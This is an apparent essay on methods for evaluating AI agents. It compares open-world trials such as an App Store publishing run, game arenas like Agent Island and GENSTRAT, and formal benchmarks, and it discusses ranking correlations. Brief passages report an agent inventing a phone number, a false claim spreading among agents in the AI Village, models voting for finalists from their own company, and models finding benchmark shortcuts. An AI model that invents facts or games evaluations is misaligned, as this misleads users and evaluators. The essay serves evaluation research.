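| Open-world evaluations | The AI Village, Anthropic's C compiler | What an agent can do on a long, messy task | Few runs and no standard score |

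Five criteria distinguish the last level. The task runs in a live setting, would take a person days or weeks, and is one of only a few. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators rely mainly on the logs. No single criterion is decisive. The C compiler project, for example, ran in a sandbox but fits the other criteria well enough to count.

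The grading method can also move a task from one level to another. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand. In the GDPval-AA version, a language model does the grading, which makes it more like an ordinary agent benchmark.

Most arenas fit the fourth level best. A test with several agents isn't necessarily open-world. AI Diplomacy and Vending-Bench Arena, for example, run in closed software and have a numerical score, but much of what researchers learned from them came from reading messages and diaries.

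### What the App Store trial revealed

Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, mainly to test how it handled the bureaucracy rather than the programming. The agent had to arrange security certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. This cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total.

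In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues count two errors, the lost login details and the invented phone number. Only the first needed human intervention. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app was published would have marked the run as a success and missed both errors.

It would also have missed an improvement the agent made without being asked. During the wait, the agent handed its status checks to smaller helper agents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of continuous checking would have cost $8,400.

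The trial did not test whether the agent could answer a complaint or repair a rejected app, an important part of the job, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

The trial also tested only one agent. The helpers worked under that agent's direction, and nobody compared its work with and without them, so the trial is not evidence about how well groups of agents plan, persuade or coordinate. It does support the method, because reading one long run closely revealed abilities and errors that the outcome alone would not have shown.

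### What open-world tests cannot compare

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations are "not useful for comparing the accuracy of different models or agents". For example, if a second model had published the same app without errors, it might have been better at the task, or luckier, or Apple's reviewers might have treated its submission differently.

Comparing models over time is harder still, because solutions keep accumulating online. The team published its agent's logs so that others could check the analysis, but a future agent could find those logs and follow them. Its success would then be weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar review process.

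Human help creates another difficulty because evaluators have to decide which obstacles are incidental. The team blamed a crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent, but admits that this was a judgement call. Two careful teams could classify the same obstacles differently and so report different levels of autonomy for the same run.

### What formal benchmarks do better, and at what price

Formal benchmarks allow controlled comparisons between models. Researchers in different places can give two models the same tasks, or alter one part of a scaffold and see whether the score changes. Even a *saturated* benchmark, where the best models all score near the maximum, can still show which model is cheaper or more reliable.

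The main weakness of formal benchmarks is that they are hard to repair. A flaw may appear only when a stronger model finds a shortcut that the designers didn't anticipate. If the designers fix the task, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing, so they have to rerun the older models. An open-world evaluator can find many such flaws in a practice run and fix them before the real one.

Arenas can be almost as controlled as question sets, but that control is expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Game Arena turned ten games into a benchmark that it can update as new models appear. Each release fixes the game rules, prompts, model versions and scoring. By November 2026, 39 models had played 147,015 games at a cost of $1.44 million, or about $37,000 per model.

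Software that schedules games where they are most informative kept the cost much lower by cutting the number of games by about 62%. Pairs of models within 40 Elo points of each other played 96% of the maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. To check that this didn't distort the ranking, the team replayed the method on an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played in full. The method needed 24% of the games and produced almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.997).

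Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the combined ranking by 63 points. But eight of the ten games have only two players, and the two team games fill each team with copies of one model. The ten games don't include Werewolf, which Game Arena had used earlier. No model had to win over a third party or work with an unfamiliar partner, so the ranking provides little evidence of either ability. Plomecka and colleagues themselves call for more games with many players and partly shared interests.

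A combined rating can also hide differences between games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart. Opus 5 won their board-game matchups except in chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. A user who wants an agent to negotiate would learn more from the results for each game.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) attempts to build a benchmark that keeps the interaction among several models. In each game, seven models hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one another out, and the eliminated players choose the winner from the last two. There is no answer key to memorise, and a better model can always beat the current leader. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first, winning 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equally likely to win.

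The voting also introduced a bias that a question set wouldn't have. Although the players' names were hidden, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than for one from another company. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. A model's chance of winning may therefore depend on how many models from its own company are voting, but the rating system treats its skill as the same whichever models it plays with. Murphy acknowledges that this calls the scoring model into question. GPT-5.5 had a large lead, so the bias may not explain its first place, but smaller gaps are less reliable.

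### Are static sandboxes inadequate?

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally to controlled multi-agent tests. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, they argue that predefined tasks, closed settings and narrow scores can't capture the complexity of real societies. They want simulations in which agents and their environment keep changing each other, so that new norms and institutions can develop. They consider unpredictability desirable, and would study even an agent's hallucinations for what these reveal about the system's design.

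The AI Village gives this argument some support. An episode there involving a contact list that didn't exist showed how a false claim can spread through a group, and benchmark designers probably wouldn't have thought to write a task about it.

Generated environments partly answer the objection. ALEM's worlds change with every episode while its scoring rule stays the same, so a sandbox can vary a great deal and still be measurable. But ALEM's designers decided in advance which achievements count, and its agents can't change the rules or earn points for goals they invent. The objection is strong for studies of how norms develop, but much weaker for tests of which team coordinates better.

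Co-evolution also makes models harder to compare. Suppose one group of agents agrees on the first day to share its tools and another group doesn't. A month later, the two groups have different economies, and the gap between them may come from one early message rather than from any lasting difference between the models. An evaluator would have to run many copies of each society to find out. Chen and colleagues review existing systems and propose a research programme. They argue for building such simulations but don't provide evidence that the simulations measure agents better.

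### Do arenas and benchmarks agree?

One way to check an arena is to see whether it ranks models in roughly the same order as other tests. Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.651 between their Diplomacy scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena is a widely used measure of general quality, though it isn't strictly a formal benchmark because users bring their own questions.

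Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings have a correlation of 0.651. Squaring that gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 42% if the relationship is a straight line. The other 58% could reflect abilities that chat doesn't test, but it could also reflect chance, the prompt or skill specific to playing France.

The correlation of 0.651 is a rough estimate. If it was calculated from all 13 models that Duffy and colleagues benchmarked, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.88. Noise in the scores also tends to lower a correlation. If only 80% of the variation in the Diplomacy averages reflected lasting differences between models, the correlation without that noise would be 0.651 / √0.8, or about 0.73.

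Even a precise measure of how closely open-ended tests and formal benchmarks agree would be hard to interpret. Agreement may suggest that an open-ended test is valid, since a test of strategy that ranked the most capable models last would be suspicious. It may also suggest that the test is redundant, because an evaluator who can predict the Diplomacy ranking from chat ratings has little reason to run the games. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, since it could come from an ability the benchmarks don't measure or from a bad test.

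Conventional measures agree with each other to varying degrees. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 across 53 models between Chatbot Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.75 across 20 models between Chatbot Arena ratings and a combined index from the company Artificial Analysis. The first comparison may have covered a wider range of ability, which usually raises a correlation. Diplomacy's 0.651 doesn't look unusually low compared with 0.75.

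#### Further comparisons from 2026

Some games seem to measure the same things as formal benchmarks. *AI GameStore* (2026), which tests models on games made for people, ranks seven models almost exactly as the Artificial Analysis index does (correlation 0.94). Its planning scores also agree well with scores on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order (correlation 0.82). But strong models tend to do well at everything, so this agreement doesn't establish that the planning score measures planning specifically. To show that, the score would have to agree more closely with other planning tests than with tests of other skills, such as vision.

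Rankings from other games match some benchmarks more closely than others. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares the ranking of five models in dialogue games with four outside rankings. Of the ten possible pairs of models, the games and LMArena put eight in the same order. The games agreed with GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) on seven pairs, with Humanity's Last Exam (questions at the limits of expert knowledge) on six, and with BrowseComp (searching the web) on five, which is no better than chance.

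One would expect this pattern if the games measured conversational skill. With only five models, though, a random order would agree with LMArena on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time. Much of the disagreement also came from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third in the games but 91st on LMArena.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) comes closest to testing separately whether a benchmark is valid and whether it duplicates existing ones. Its ranking of eleven models in strategic games has a correlation of 0.75 with LMArena, so the two overlap considerably. The researchers then tested which ranking better predicted ten of the models' results in three new games. They fixed their analysis before looking up any LMArena scores. The original game ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the new results, compared with 0.68 for LMArena. After controlling for LMArena scores, the game ranking's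 correlation was still 0.98 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.00).

The original games therefore measured something stable that chat ratings miss. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better in both sets of games than its LMArena rank suggests, and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse. A later check with six new games gave a lower and much less certain figure of 0.90 (interval 0.34 to 1.00). The stable ability may be strategic reasoning, but it could also include skill at following the rules and format of text games. Predicting results in one game from results in another is also easier than predicting how an agent will negotiate a real contract.

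Multi-agent tests don't always agree with each other either. *SocialGym* ranks ten models over 18 competitive games. The ranking from its games without communication has a correlation of only 0.59 with the full ranking, and the ranking from its two-player games has a correlation of only 0.69, even though the full ranking includes those games. The choice of arena can therefore matter as much as the choice between an arena and a benchmark.

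To check whether an expensive arena is redundant, an evaluator could copy the design of *GENSTRAT* and test whether the arena predicts results on a new task better than cheap existing scores do. The new task should resemble the work the agents will actually do. If the arena adds nothing to the prediction, its ranking isn't worth the money, although its transcripts may be.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | What to report | What remains uncertain |
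|---|---|---|---|
| Can it happen? | An open-world run with a generous budget | Proof that the event happened, and every human intervention | How often it happens, since one success is only an existence proof |
| How often does it happen? | Many runs of one defined situation | The rate, its interval and the number of opportunities | Whether the rate is similar elsewhere |
| Which model is better? | A formal benchmark, or an arena with the same opponents and conditions for every model | Scores by task or role, with errors counted separately | Whether the order holds for other tasks or opponents |
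| What causes it? | Two versions of a test that differ in one respect, with runs assigned at random | The difference between the versions | Whether the same cause operates outside the test |

A project can move through these questions in order. The invented phone number in the App Store trial could be the start of one:

1. **Observe an open run.** The log shows that an agent made up a fact instead of asking for it. One case is enough to make the behaviour worth studying.
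2. **Turn the observation into a claim that could be false.** For example, agents invent missing facts more often when their instructions count requests for help against them.
3. **Rebuild the moment in a sandbox.** The agent fills in a copy of the form, with the penalty for asking in half of the runs and without it in the rest. To study coordination, the evaluator can give the phone number to a second agent and see whether the first one asks for it. Runs in which the first agent already has the number serve as a baseline for its ability to complete the form.
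4. **Compare models.** This takes many forms with different missing facts, some of which the evaluator keeps private, and enough runs to detect a difference worth knowing about.
5. **Return to a live task.** With the consent of whoever receives the forms, the evaluator checks whether agents that asked for help in the sandbox also ask when the form is real. If they don't, the sandbox probably left out something that matters, such as a long wait or a crowded memory file, and the new logs are the place to look for it.
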